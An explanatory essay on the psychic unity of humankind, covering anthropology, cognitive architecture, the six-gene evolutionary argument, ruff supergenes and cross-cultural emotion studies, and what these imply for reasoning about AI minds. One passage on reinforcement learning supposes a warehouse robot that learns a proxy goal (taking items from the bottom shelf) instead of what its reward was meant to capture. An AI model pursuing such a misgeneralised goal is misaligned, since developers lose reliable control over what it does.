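# The psychic unity of humankind and the human mind as a baseline for reasoning about AI

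## The claim that human minds share one design, and how it is applied to AI

The psychic unity of humankind is the claim that all human populations share the same basic mental make-up, whatever their culture. Anthropologists developed it in the nineteenth century, when many European scholars ranked peoples by supposed mental level. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, later supported it with a genetic argument. Proponents accept that people differ, but hold that they share underlying capacities, such as those for memory, learning, perception and language.

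Writers on artificial intelligence apply the idea that human minds share one design in two opposing ways. Some warn that human intuitions about minds may fit only that design, because everyone has spent a lifetime among minds that share it. Others expect AI to resemble people, chiefly because developers now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing. Both groups use the human mind as a baseline for reasoning about another kind of mind. How useful that baseline is depends on what exactly people share and on whether anything would cause a machine to share it.

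### Psychic unity in anthropology

Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German ship's doctor turned ethnologist who travelled for some twenty-five years, gave the idea its classic form. He held that every person inherits the same "elementary ideas", which come from bodily mechanisms common to the species. Geography and history then produce local versions, or "folk ideas", which appear as myths and customs. Nobody can observe elementary ideas directly, so Bastian proposed to describe many societies, break their shared beliefs down into folk ideas, group these by region, and infer from the resemblances between regions what all people must have in common. The last step is the weak point, because two peoples may also tell similar myths if one borrowed from the other or if both live beside rivers that flood. Bastian largely ruled out borrowing by assuming that customs seldom spread between regions. He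 also rejected Darwin's theory, so his account of human unity did not rely on natural selection.

Franz Boas, who worked under Bastian at the ethnological museum in Berlin and later founded the American school of anthropology, used the idea of mental unity to argue against ranking peoples. In *The Mind of Primitive Man*, Boas (1901) examined three capacities that "primitive" peoples (the usual word at the time) supposedly lacked or had only weakly: abstraction, impulse control, and choice according to value. He concluded that all peoples share these capacities.

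Boas argued largely by showing that observers had compared unlike situations. Travellers blamed weak will when the men they hired dawdled, but the men had no reason to care about the traveller's schedule. Boas looked instead for cases where a people's own customs demand restraint, such as Inuit communities on the edge of starvation who leave the seals on the ice alone because a religious rule forbids the hunt. Another traveller had reported that people on the west coast of Vancouver Island grew weary after a few questions. Boas, who knew the same communities, replied that the questions bored them and that he had often been the one to tire first. These communities also planned elaborate exchanges of property without memory aids.

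These examples undermine the evidence for a ranking, but they are not measurements. Boas showed that the arguments for deep differences were bad. He called his conclusions "on the whole, negative" and allowed that these faculties might be somewhat more developed in some groups than in others.

The French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl took the opposing view in 1910, when he described two basic mentalities. In his account, people with a "primitive mentality" do not separate the supernatural from ordinary reality, try to act on the world through "mystical participation" in it, and leave contradictions unresolved, whereas modern people use reflection and logic. He thus placed the difference in the laws of thought themselves, where Boas saw no fundamental difference. Lévy-Bruhl later softened the contrast, observing in notebooks published after his death that non-logical thinking is also common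 in modern societies, for instance in gambling. This is a large concession, because if both ways of thinking occur in every society, peoples differ in when they use each, and a believer in psychic unity can accept that.

### Three claims under one name

Part of the trouble is that "psychic unity" can stand for at least three claims, listed here by how much they assert:

- **The capacity claim:** no people lacks a mental capacity that others have.
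- **The mechanism claim:** all people exercise these capacities with the same inner machinery.
- **The values claim:** all people share the same basic values.

People everywhere could share the same mental capacities without sharing the same values. Boas wrote that every people has ethical standards, but that we must distinguish having a standard from having a particular code. His readers thought it shamefully ungrateful not to care for an aged parent, while he reported that Inuit children had a filial duty to kill parents who had become helpless. Both peoples make moral choices, but their codes require opposite actions.

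A defender of the values claim could answer that both codes express the same deeper value, something like duty to one's parents. That may be true, but the more abstract a shared value is, the less it helps predict what anyone will do, which is what most people want a baseline for.

Evidence that all people share a capacity does not establish that they share the mechanism behind it, either. Two pocket calculators can both add while their chips work quite differently, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realizability. So the fact that every known people tells stories does not show how they do it, and it reveals even less about what they care about.

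### Architecture, goals, beliefs and skills

The mechanism claim needs a precise sense of "machinery", and cognitive scientists took one from computing. A mind's functional architecture is its relatively fixed set of mechanisms (for memory, learning, perception and control) that process its changing beliefs and goals. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, compare it to the design of a computer, which can keep inventories, play games or edit manuscripts depending on the program in its memory. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, put the relation as a formula:

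behaviour = architecture × content

The multiplication sign is a figure of speech. An architecture without content does nothing, and the same architecture with different content behaves differently.

For example, a shopper might go to the supermarket without a list, with the goal of buying supper for four. The shopper's beliefs include that the shop closes at eight and that there is rice at home, and their skills include knowing a recipe and finding the right aisle. All of these can change by tomorrow, when the goal may be a birthday present and the shopper may have learned that the rice ran out last week. The shopper's mental architecture stays the same, and its features partly explain why the shopper forgets to buy milk. They include a short-term memory that keeps only a few items active at once, a visual system that recognizes a familiar packet on a crowded shelf, and a learning process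 that makes the tenth visit quicker than the first.

Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, proposed a test for telling architecture from skill. A function belongs to the architecture only if it is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that the person's goals, beliefs and inferences cannot influence it. Suppose someone offers the shopper a hundred pounds to remember twelve items. The shopper will try harder, repeat the items under their breath, or make a word out of the first letters, and may well succeed. These tricks are skills, because the shopper's use of them changes with the reward. If the number of items the shopper can hold without any trick stays the same however much money is offered, that limit is a candidate for architecture. Pylyshyn argued that many models of the time failed the test because they treated some functions as fixed when those functions change with what people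 know and want.

The architecture is also hard to see. As Newell and colleagues point out, behaviour depends on the goal, the task and the person's knowledge as well, and if the architecture supported these perfectly it would be invisible: an observer could predict everything from goal, task and knowledge alone. It shows up in the shortfall, in slips, memory errors, illusions and reaction times. They suggest studying responses so quick that strategy has little time to operate, and looking for regularities that hold across very different tasks. One such regularity is the power law of practice,

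T = aN^(−b)

where T is the time a person needs on the Nth attempt and a and b are positive constants for the task. Each doubling of practice cuts the time by the same percentage. If our shopper needs 100 seconds at the self-checkout on the first visit and 80 on the second, the law gives 64 on the fourth and about 51 on the eighth. A pattern that appears almost regardless of the task is unlikely to come from knowledge of any one task, which is why researchers have looked to the architecture to explain it.

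The distinction between architecture and goals is not always clear. Hunger, fear and attachment to one's children seem to be fixed parts of the architecture, but they also give people things to want. Boas counted the emotions that a stimulus produces among the laws of the mind's organisation. If an architecture includes drives, people who share it will also share some goals, so the claim about shared mechanisms implies a small part of the claim about shared values. How much it implies is an empirical question. The Inuit case suggests that people with the same feelings about their parents can still recognise opposite duties towards them.

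### From human unity to a warning about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, based an argument about AI on the mechanism claim. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts a strong form of the claim because sexual reproduction spreads any complex evolved mechanism through the whole species. He then argues that people do not notice what is universal. An anthropologist who visits a newly discovered people will record their stories but is unlikely to report, as a finding, that they tell stories at all. Similarly, people do not check a room for oxygen before they enter it or ask whether a new acquaintance can feel joy. The assumption that others share these traits almost never fails among humans, so people do not realize they are making it, and they carry it over to an AI.

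In a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) had already described how the error arises. Humans evolved to predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place, which works when both are built alike. His example is a stock image from old science-fiction magazines, in which an insect-like alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and assumed the alien would too, probably without ever reasoning that giant insects share human tastes.

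Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Participants firmly professed that God can be in several places and attend to several events at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. A separate group heard otherwise identical stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered the entire earth, and made the same kind of error significantly less often. This is decent evidence that people can attribute human limits to a being even when they say it doesn't have them. But the experiment tested only ideas about place and attention, so it is weak evidence about whether people misjudge an AI's motives. The lower error rate for the computer also suggests that people make some allowance for the kind of mind they are thinking about.

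The argument shows only that a system's intelligence is not enough to conclude that it will have a particular human trait. The system might still have the trait because a designer copied it, because every capable mind needs it, or because the system learned it from training data. Yudkowsky's further claim, that humans occupy a tiny corner of the space of possible minds, needs a separate defence.

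*Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, updates the warning. It also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that an AI must be cold and literal, like a stereotypical machine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to cause disaster, but they reject the prediction that overworked AIs will take revenge on humanity, because vengefulness depends on particular human circuitry that an intelligent machine need not have.

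In the discussion around the LessWrong post *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, one commenter disputes this warning and calls the fear of anthropomorphising AI a blind spot. The commenter argues that a thinking machine belongs in a class with humans and almost nothing else, and that people who expected AI to be human-like correctly predicted the success of brain-inspired methods and the need for a long education. I think these are fair points about how such systems learn, but they don't yet cover what the systems will want.

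### Three uses of a human baseline

Some of this disagreement comes from using the human mind for different purposes. One is as a template for filling in the parts of another mind. Engineers do this deliberately. Soar, for example, began around 1980 as an attempt at a unified theory of human cognition, and Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, presents it as a set of fixed building blocks for AI agents whose abilities approach those of people. A forecaster who expects an AI to resent its working hours is also using a template, but with less justification, because engineers know which human features they built in, while the forecaster has to argue that the AI has each one.

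Researchers can also use the human mind as a measuring standard by giving people and a machine the same task and comparing the results. This does not assume that the two work alike, but the task must be the same for both, and Boas faulted the travellers on this point. If the shopper hears twelve items once and a computer can reread them at will, the difference in scores reflects the conditions as much as the minds. Equal scores also do not show that the two used the same method.

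Finally, people are proof that one kind of mind is possible. Newell and colleagues list ten requirements on human cognition, among them acting in real time, using language, learning continuously from experience and living in a community. Humans meet all ten, so a physical system can meet them. This proof is as secure as any in the subject, but it is very limited, because one example doesn't show how many other kinds of mind could meet the requirements or what goals they would have.

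### How developers shape AI systems

A reward function is a rule that scores the outcomes of a learning system's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system takes an action, receives a score, and is adjusted by a learning algorithm so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The target is usually a total such as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot that collects groceries in a warehouse might receive one point for each correct item. If the developer adds a penalty for broken eggs, the same robot with the same learning algorithm will learn to move differently. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), an answer to Yudkowsky, describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. That is close to the distinction between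 goals and architecture, but the reward function is the developer's scoring rule, and the robot's behaviour may end up organised around something else. If the correct items were always on the bottom shelf during training, the robot may have learned only to take things from the bottom shelf.

A language model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers show it vast amounts of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a legal judgment or a quarrel in the style of the text so far. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning system. Developers train it on examples of good answers, on ratings of its own answers, and on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer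 can check. This is the stage that uses reward functions. A persona is a character that the model can simulate. The base model can produce many personas, and post-training makes one of them, the helpful assistant, the default that users meet.

A language model can therefore be human-like in its behaviour, its mechanism or its motives, and the distinction matters. An assistant asked to play a forgetful shopper will write a convincing complaint about coming home without the milk, because people have written many such complaints. The complaint resembles human behaviour, but it is not evidence that the network has a short-term memory that holds only a few items, or that it wanted milk.

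## The six-gene calculation: why sexual reproduction should make minds alike

Bastian and Boas argued for mental unity from what people say and do. The genetic argument starts from how people reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave it its standard form in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They wanted to explain how practically everyone can have a unique set of genes when anatomists find the same organs, connected in the same way, in almost every human body.

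### From interlocking parts to universal genes

The argument concerns complex adaptations, evolved mechanisms that work only when many genes contribute together. Tooby and Cosmides expected most mental mechanisms to be of this kind, partly because AI researchers had discovered that a program needs a lot of procedure even to move half a dozen toy blocks. The parts of such a mechanism have to fit one another, as the parts of a car engine do. A mechanic can change the colour of the radiator hose without any effect, or fit a slightly better part for a slight gain, but a part of a radically different design will stop the engine unless the mechanic also changes the parts around it.

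Building an organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes by their estimate, and even bacteria have sets of more than 50 genes that must act together. Each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs, their children would inherit part of each set and have neither system complete. Children avoid this problem because both parents carry both sets. A man has the genes for building a uterus, which are inactive in him, and he passes them on to his daughters.

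The same reasoning applies to a mental mechanism that needs 100 genes. Because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes every generation, a child will reliably inherit all 100 only if practically everyone has them. Tooby and Cosmides concluded that people of the same sex and age have nearly the same functional architecture. Where a species does contain distinct designs, they expected every individual to carry the genes for both, with a single gene or an environmental cue acting as the switch between them. For example, a gene on the Y chromosome starts male development in humans, while the temperature of the eggs determines sex in alligators.

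They still had to explain why human genes vary so much, and they proposed parasites as the cause. Parasites evolve quickly and adapt to whatever proteins are common among their hosts, so having unusual proteins is an advantage. In their analogy, people are like three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The layouts are identical to the residents, but termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two. This is a hypothesis about why the variation exists, and the argument about complex adaptations doesn't depend on it.

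### Innate and manifest psychology

Tooby and Cosmides distinguish a person's innate psychology from their manifest psychology. The innate part consists of evolved mechanisms and the programs that build them during development. The manifest part is what an observer can see, such as traits, habits, fears and beliefs. The same innate psychology can produce different manifest ones when its mechanisms receive different inputs. If everyone has a mechanism for learning to fear snakes, a person who grew up watching others panic at snakes may have a phobia while a neighbour has none, even though their innate psychology is the same. This distinction is close to the one between architecture and content in the shopper example, but it adds the claim that the architecture evolved.

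The distinction also changes what a high heritability means. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within some population, that comes from genetic differences. Genes are responsible for legs, but having two legs has a heritability of about zero because almost everyone is born with two. A universal mental mechanism would likewise have a heritability near zero. High heritability suggests that selection has not made a trait uniform, which Tooby and Cosmides took as a sign that the trait is probably not itself an adaptation.

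Even a heritable difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in mental machinery. Suppose everyone has an identical mechanism that produces aggression when aggression is likely to benefit them. Aggression will benefit large, strong people more often. Since size and strength are partly heritable, aggressiveness will be partly heritable too, though the mechanism does not vary. Tooby and Cosmides call this "reactive heritability".

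They regarded most of the remaining heritable differences as noise, or as by-products of the genetic variety that parasites select for. They ask the reader to imagine identical people who each receive 10,000 microscopic brain lesions in random places. The lesions would leave the basic design intact but change thousands of small quantities, such as how easily someone loses their temper or how well they remember faces. I find this view less secure than the claim about complex mechanisms. Reshuffling explains why people should not inherit wholly different designs, but it does not show that the remaining simple differences are useless. They also said they would be surprised if no local population had adapted in some small way, for instance in its average threshold for anger.

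### Six genes at 10%

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* puts numbers on the argument. Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation with six interdependent parts and one gene for each. Every gene is present in 10% of the population, independently of the others. The chance that a given person has all six is

0.1⁶ = 1/1,000,000

In a population of 10,000, such a person would turn up about once in a hundred generations. They would probably not pass the mechanism on. If they have one copy of each gene and their partner has none, each child has only a 1 in 64 chance of inheriting all six.

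The effect on selection is more important. Suppose one of these genes raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by 10%, a very large benefit in evolutionary terms, but only when the other five are present. They are all present in 0.1⁵ of carriers, or one in 100,000. The average advantage over all carriers is therefore

0.10 × 0.00001 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

Chance outweighs selection this weak. Gene frequencies drift because some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to the gene. As a rule of thumb, drift has more effect than selection when a gene's advantage is below about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding individuals. For N = 10,000 the threshold is 1/20,000, or 50 in a million, which is fifty times our gene's average advantage. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the population has 20,000. If 2,000 of them are the useful version, an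 advantage of one in a million adds 0.002 copies per generation, or one copy every 500 generations. Chance typically changes the number by about 40 copies, up or down, in a single generation.

The calculation is rough, since it treats a gene as something a person either has or lacks. If 10% of all copies are the useful version and one copy is enough, about 19% of people benefit. About one person in 4,000 then has all five partner genes, and the average advantage rises to 25 in a million, still only half the threshold. The threshold also depends on population size. With a million breeding individuals, it falls to 0.5 in a million, and selection could just about act on the original advantage.

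According to Yudkowsky, a complex adaptation evolves one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself. Once nearly everyone has A, a gene B that works only with A can spread too, and the same then holds for C. The later genes also tend to keep the earlier ones from changing, because a change that would improve A in isolation may break B or C. Some of the genes that control the development of human embryos have recognizable counterparts in fruit flies.

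### Does a gene's partner have to be universal?

Tim Tyler objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that B can spread before nearly everyone has A. If 20% of people have A, and B does no harm without it, then B has a fifth of the advantage it would have if everyone had A. That can be more than enough for B to spread. If B gives a 10% benefit to people who have A, its average advantage is 2%, which is 400 times the drift threshold in a population of 10,000.

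Tyler's proviso that B does no harm on its own is important. Suppose B brings a benefit s when its partner is present, which happens with frequency p, and a cost c when the partner is absent. Its average effect is ps − (1 − p)c, so B spreads if

ps > (1 − p)c

With s at 10% and p at 20%, B can spread if its disadvantage is below 2.5%. If the disadvantage is 5%, B can spread only once more than a third of the population has its partner.

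When a gene needs several partners, p is the chance that all of them are present. The table applies the condition to one of the six genes, assuming a benefit of 10% and five equally common partners.

| Frequency of each partner | Chance that all five are present | Average advantage if there is no cost | Cost above which the gene declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
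| 50% | 3.1% | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 80% | 33% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 59% | 5.9% | 14% |

Tyler is right that "nearly universal" is too strong a requirement. If carrying the gene does no harm, selection has a stronger effect than drift in a population of 10,000 once each of the other five genes reaches a frequency of about 22%. Yudkowsky's choice of 10% is below that threshold. But what happens once the genes pass it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. As each gene becomes more common, the advantage of the other five increases, so they become more common too. Unless something halts this process, it continues until practically everyone has all six.

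In the form that survives, the argument is that a mechanism built from many interdependent genes scattered across the chromosomes will not persist in only a minority of a population. Two such mechanisms will not persist side by side either, because interbreeding scrambles them. This is still enough to support Yudkowsky's claims that there can be no comic-book mutants with elaborate powers and that Einstein had very nearly the same brain design as everyone else. The argument requires the genes to be both scattered and interdependent, and biologists have studied what happens when either condition is missing.

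### The ruff

The ruff, a Eurasian wading bird, has three inherited types of male. Independents, which make up 80–95% of males, usually have a dark collar of display feathers and aggressively defend small courts on a shared mating ground. Satellites are slightly smaller, mostly have white collars, and hold no territory. A satellite joins an independent on his court, where the two display together and then compete for the females they attract. Faeders, fewer than 1% of males, are small and look like females, which lets them get close and mate quickly when a female is ready. The types also differ in hormones and testis size. Together, these look like the kind of inherited, coordinated differences that sexual reproduction should prevent.

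By 2016, geneticists had sequenced the bird's genome and found the explanation. Satellites and faeders carry an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that broke off about 3.8 million years ago and rejoined back to front. The inversion is 4.5 million DNA letters long and, according to *Gene Expression Modification by an Autosomal Inversion*, contains no more than 125 genes. Normally the two chromosomes of a pair line up and exchange segments when an animal makes eggs or sperm. A reversed stretch does not line up properly with a normal one, so its genes stay together and pass to the chick as a block. Biologists call such a block a supergene, a cluster of genes that controls complex traits (McGrath, 2023, *Unmasking the Supergene Beneath the Ruff's Mating Strategies*).

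The faeder version is older. The satellite version arose around 500,000 years ago, when a rare exchange put some of the normal sequence back into the block. Every satellite or faeder has one inverted copy and one normal copy, because birds with two inverted copies do not survive. One end of the inversion cuts through a gene that cells need to divide. In a captive flock, researchers looked at 36 offspring of parents that both carried the faeder version. About nine should have had two copies, but none did.

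In their main text, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that sexual reproduction breaks up linked genes throughout the genome, and that genes therefore do not form organized "superunits". The ruff shows that this was too strong as a general statement about animals. In a more careful footnote, they allowed for limited linkage and said there was no evidence that something like 100 working genes had ever joined into one supergene in humans. The ruff does not contradict this narrower claim. Humans carry inversions too, but no known human inversion divides people into types that differ as male ruffs do.

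It is also unclear how many of the 125 genes affect the three types. *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (Loveland, Zemella and colleagues, 2025) linked the differences in male hormones to a single gene in the block, HSD17B2. The enzyme it codes for converts testosterone into a weaker hormone, and the gene was more active in the blood of low-testosterone males. A conference abstract, *Dissecting the transcriptomic basis of behavioural differences between male morphs of ruffs*, adds that changes in this gene can cause modest changes in the activity of hundreds of others. That would make the supergene work partly like a switch. HSD17B2 is probably not the only gene in the block that matters, since a pigment gene there is the most likely reason for the satellites' white feathers.

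Most of the genes needed to build a satellite male must lie outside the inversion and be shared by all ruffs. Even females have some of the behaviour in latent form. When researchers gave females testosterone implants, the birds became aggressive in ways that identified them as independents or satellites. We would expect this if all ruffs carry the basic program and the inversion modifies it.

Something must also keep the types coexisting, or one would eventually replace the others. *Intralocus conflicts associated with a supergene* (2022) reports that faeder females in a captive flock laid less often, produced eggs of a different average size and lost more offspring than females without the inversion. The researchers infer that unusually successful faeder males make up for this. The ruff is a real exception, but it took both an accident that locked genes together and a long-lasting balance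 of harms and benefits.

A supergene may be unnecessary when genes are not interdependent. Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, simulated a species whose males differ in whether they court females and whether they care for the young. In one version, the relevant genes sat together in a supergene, and in another they were scattered at random. Each gene raised or lowered a male's score for a trait, and he had the trait if the score passed a threshold. Over 12,000 generations, the two versions behaved much alike.

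This result is compatible with the six-gene calculation. A person with five of Yudkowsky's six genes gets no benefit, whereas a simulated male with most of the courtship genes can still court as well as any other. The simulation represents only the score that turns courtship on, not the machinery of courtship itself. It suggests that many scattered genes can act together as a switch, which Tooby and Cosmides did not consider, but it does not show that such genes can maintain two different kinds of machinery.

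### What can still differ between people

Sex differences are the clearest exception in humans, because both sexes carry the genes for both designs and neither sex can replace the other. Yudkowsky adds that we should expect the sexes to differ emotionally only where selection pushed them in opposite directions. Otherwise a trait that helps one sex will appear in both, and he gives male nipples as an example.

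People can also differ in degree. Everyone may have the same mechanism for anger, but some people get angry much more easily. Yudkowsky explains Einstein as someone who happened to inherit a dozen fairly ordinary improvements that worked well together, of which each child would have received only about half. Because a complex mechanism depends on every one of its genes, a single broken gene can disable it, so a small minority may lack something that everyone else has. In phenylketonuria, for example, a fault in one gene stops the body from processing a component of protein, which damages the brain if untreated.

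Development can also make minds differ without any genetic difference. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a child who suffers violence receives evidence about the kind of society they will live in, and that universal mechanisms may respond by lowering the threshold for aggression. They suggest this could explain why abused children are more often aggressive as adults. The explanation is hard to test because parents who hit their children may also pass on genes for a short temper.

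Finally, a simple trait whose gene works without rare partners can spread by selection thousands of years before a new complex mechanism could evolve. Kaj Sotala bases a reply on this in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010). Sotala summarises *The 10,000 Year Explosion*, by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, which grants that the last 50,000 years were probably too short for new complex adaptations but argues that minor ones can spread fast and have large effects. DNA from skeletons indicates that 7,000–8,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk as an adult, whereas about 80% of people there have it today. The book puts the fitness advantage behind such changes at 2 or 3 percent or more, at least 20,000 times the average advantage in the six-gene calculation.

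Dogs are the book's best evidence that minor changes can matter for minds. Most breeds are at most a couple of centuries old. By Sotala's account, border collies learn a new command after about 5 repetitions and then respond correctly 95% of the time, while basset hounds need 80–100 repetitions to reach 25%. These breeds presumably have the same basic learning machinery, so "only a difference of degree" can still be a large difference. But breeders decided which dogs would mate, which is far stronger selection than human groups have experienced, so we would need separate evidence that selection had similar effects on people.

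The example of dogs also weakens a popular argument for human similarity. Tooby and Cosmides cite the finding that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8% between tribes or nations of the same "race" and 7% between "races". Sotala points out that about 70% of the genetic variation in dogs is within breeds, yet breeds differ visibly because many small genetic differences push in the same direction. So the percentages alone cannot settle how alike human groups are. However, the book does not establish mental differences between them either. It lists recent variants of genes that affect brain growth and brain chemistry, but biologists did not know the variants' full functions. Its explanations of supposed group differences in temperament or intelligence rely largely on conjecture about which traits past societies rewarded.

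The philosopher David Buller made a broader criticism in *Adapting Minds* (2005). He argued that selection can preserve variation as well as remove it, for instance when a strategy works best while it is rare, so we cannot conclude that a mental trait is universal merely because it is an adaptation. He also objected to the idea of a human nature, because common descent makes people members of one species whether or not they share any particular trait.

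I think Buller is right on both points, but neither refutes the narrower argument. People can share machinery even if sharing it isn't what makes them human. Tooby and Cosmides accepted that there might be strategies that work best when rare, and they described what would count as evidence. Introversion and extraversion, for example, would qualify if each were a set of traits that made sense together, if each became less advantageous as it became more common, and if the resulting balance matched the proportions in the population. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed all these tests. Even if one did, the reshuffling of genes would make it unlikely that the two types depended on separate sets of many interdependent genes.

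A larger limitation is that the argument applies only to complex adaptations and doesn't show which mental traits qualify as complex adaptations. Yudkowsky includes the basic emotions and their facial expressions, but checking this requires comparisons across cultures.

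## Facial expressions and the Müller-Lyer illusion: tests across cultures

Yudkowsky's claim about emotional expressions rests largely on photographs that the American psychologist Paul Ekman brought to New Guinea in the 1960s. The same expressions appear in *Human Universals* (1991), in which the anthropologist Donald Brown listed more than a hundred traits, such as jokes, play and body adornment, that ethnographers report from every society they have studied. Brown's list consists mostly of visible behaviour, so it is better evidence that people share capacities than that they share mental machinery.

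The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, became the best-known evidence against psychic unity. If people in some societies do not see it, culture affects even simple perception. Later research has weakened both this evidence and the evidence from facial expressions, partly because the way researchers asked the question influenced the answers in both cases.

### Ekman's studies in New Guinea

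Ekman found that people in several literate countries matched photographs of faces to the same emotion words, but they might all have learned what the expressions meant from films and magazines. Ekman (1993) explains that members of a New Guinea culture without writing could not have learned this way. In a first study, Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen found that people in such cultures usually chose the predicted emotion, though they agreed less than people in literate cultures. This may be partly because people who could not read had to remember a list of translated emotion words while they looked at each face.

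Ekman and Wallace Friesen therefore used stories in their 1971 study. They tested 189 adults and 130 children of the Fore people, choosing those who had seen no films, knew neither English nor Pidgin, and had never lived in a Western settlement. Each adult heard a short story, looked at three photographs of Western faces, and pointed to the person in the story. A university textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, reproduces the stories. In the one for sadness, someone's child or mother has died and they feel very sad. The one for fear is much longer and describes a person alone in the village, in a house with no knife, axe or bow, with a wild pig standing in the doorway.

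The table gives the adults' results. The last two columns are estimates of how many adults really recognised the face, under two assumptions about what the rest did.

| Story | Chose the predicted face | Recognised it, if the rest guessed among three faces | Recognised it, if the rest ruled out one face and then guessed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| Anger | 84% | 76% | 68% |
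| Disgust | 81% | 72% | 62% |
| Fear, with no surprised face shown | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Sadness | 79% | 69% | 58% |
| Surprise | 68% | 52% | 36% |
| Fear, with a surprised face shown | 43% | 15% | none |

If a share k of people recognise the face and the rest pick at random from three, the share who choose correctly is k + (1 − k)/3. Guessing inflates every figure in the second column, but after correcting for it, a clear majority still recognised the face for most emotions. Fear is the exception. The Fore could tell a frightened face from an angry or sad one, but hardly from a surprised one.

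The happiness result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because happiness was the only clearly pleasant emotion in the set. Anyone who could tell a pleasant face from an unpleasant one would get it right. Some stories also describe a situation from which people could work out the face. In one version of the disgust story, the person is looking at something that smells bad. A listener might pick the wrinkled nose because people wrinkle their noses at bad smells, whether or not the listener thinks of the face as a sign of disgust.

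Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognize the expressions of people in New Guinea. According to the Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions*, he asked a New Guinea man to show how his face would look if friends had come, if his child had just died, or if he was about to fight. American students then judged such poses, choosing from six emotions. They were right about 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, and roughly half the time for anger and disgust. Their accuracy was 27% for surprise and only 18% for fear, where guessing would give about 17%. A recent review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, describes the students' accuracy as high, but that is true only of some emotions.

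### When people choose their own words

Forced-choice tests can raise agreement in ways that the simple correction for guessing does not remove. People can reach the right answer by elimination, and the options suggest how to interpret the face. The psychologist James Russell showed in 1993 that people would call the standard "anger" face contempt, disgust or frustration if the list offered that word and left out anger. If he had tested only one of these lists, people would have seemed to recognize the emotion it offered.

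Defenders of universality had some answers. Frank and Stennett reported in 2001 that American students mostly chose the predicted word even when they could answer that none of the words was correct. Ekman points out that Carroll Izard had found cross-cultural agreement for most emotions even when people chose their own words. But the participants in these studies came from literate societies. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* recounts how two independent teams then tested people in small-scale societies.

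In a study published in 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues asked Americans and Himba herders from north-western Namibia to sort 36 photographs of faces into piles by emotion. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral face. The Americans made piles that roughly matched these six categories. The Himba put the smiling faces together and most of the wide-eyed ones together, but mixed the rest. They also tended to name their piles after actions, such as laughing or looking at something. When the researchers supplied emotion words to sort by, both groups moved closer to the expected pattern, though large differences remained.

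In *Recognizing spontaneous facial expressions of emotion in a small-scale society*, Crivelli and colleagues (2017) showed five photographs of Fore people, which Ekman had published as examples of basic emotions, to 32 young Trobriand Islanders from another part of Papua New Guinea. When they described the feeling in their own words, at most 16% gave Ekman's label for any one face, and for some faces nobody did. When a second group chose from a short list, the figures rose to between 13% and 38%. The photographs were the same, so much of the rise probably came from the list.

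In 2016, the same team had found that Trobriand adolescents matched the gasping, wide-eyed face, which Europeans and Americans read as fear, to anger and threat. When the researchers asked which face was threatening, Trobrianders chose the gasping face and Spaniards chose the scowl. The Trobrianders agreed with one another on a different meaning for the gasping face. This is more informative than low agreement, which might only mean that the task confused people.

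*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in Tanzania, also reports little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces.

These experiments are better evidence of how people describe and group faces than of what they can perceive. A Himba participant who makes a pile for "laughing" may well know that people who laugh are usually happy. So the sorting study shows that not everyone spontaneously sorts faces into Ekman's six categories, but it does not show that the Himba lack the mechanism he had in mind.

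### How often people make the predicted faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a large review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, covered how often people make the face predicted for an emotion, as well as how they read faces. It distinguished the chance that an angry person scowls from the chance that a scowling person is angry. Both must be high if observers are to read anger from a scowl. Barrett and her co-authors concluded that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would predict, but that they also express the same emotion in many other ways and make the same face for other reasons, such as scowling when they concentrate.

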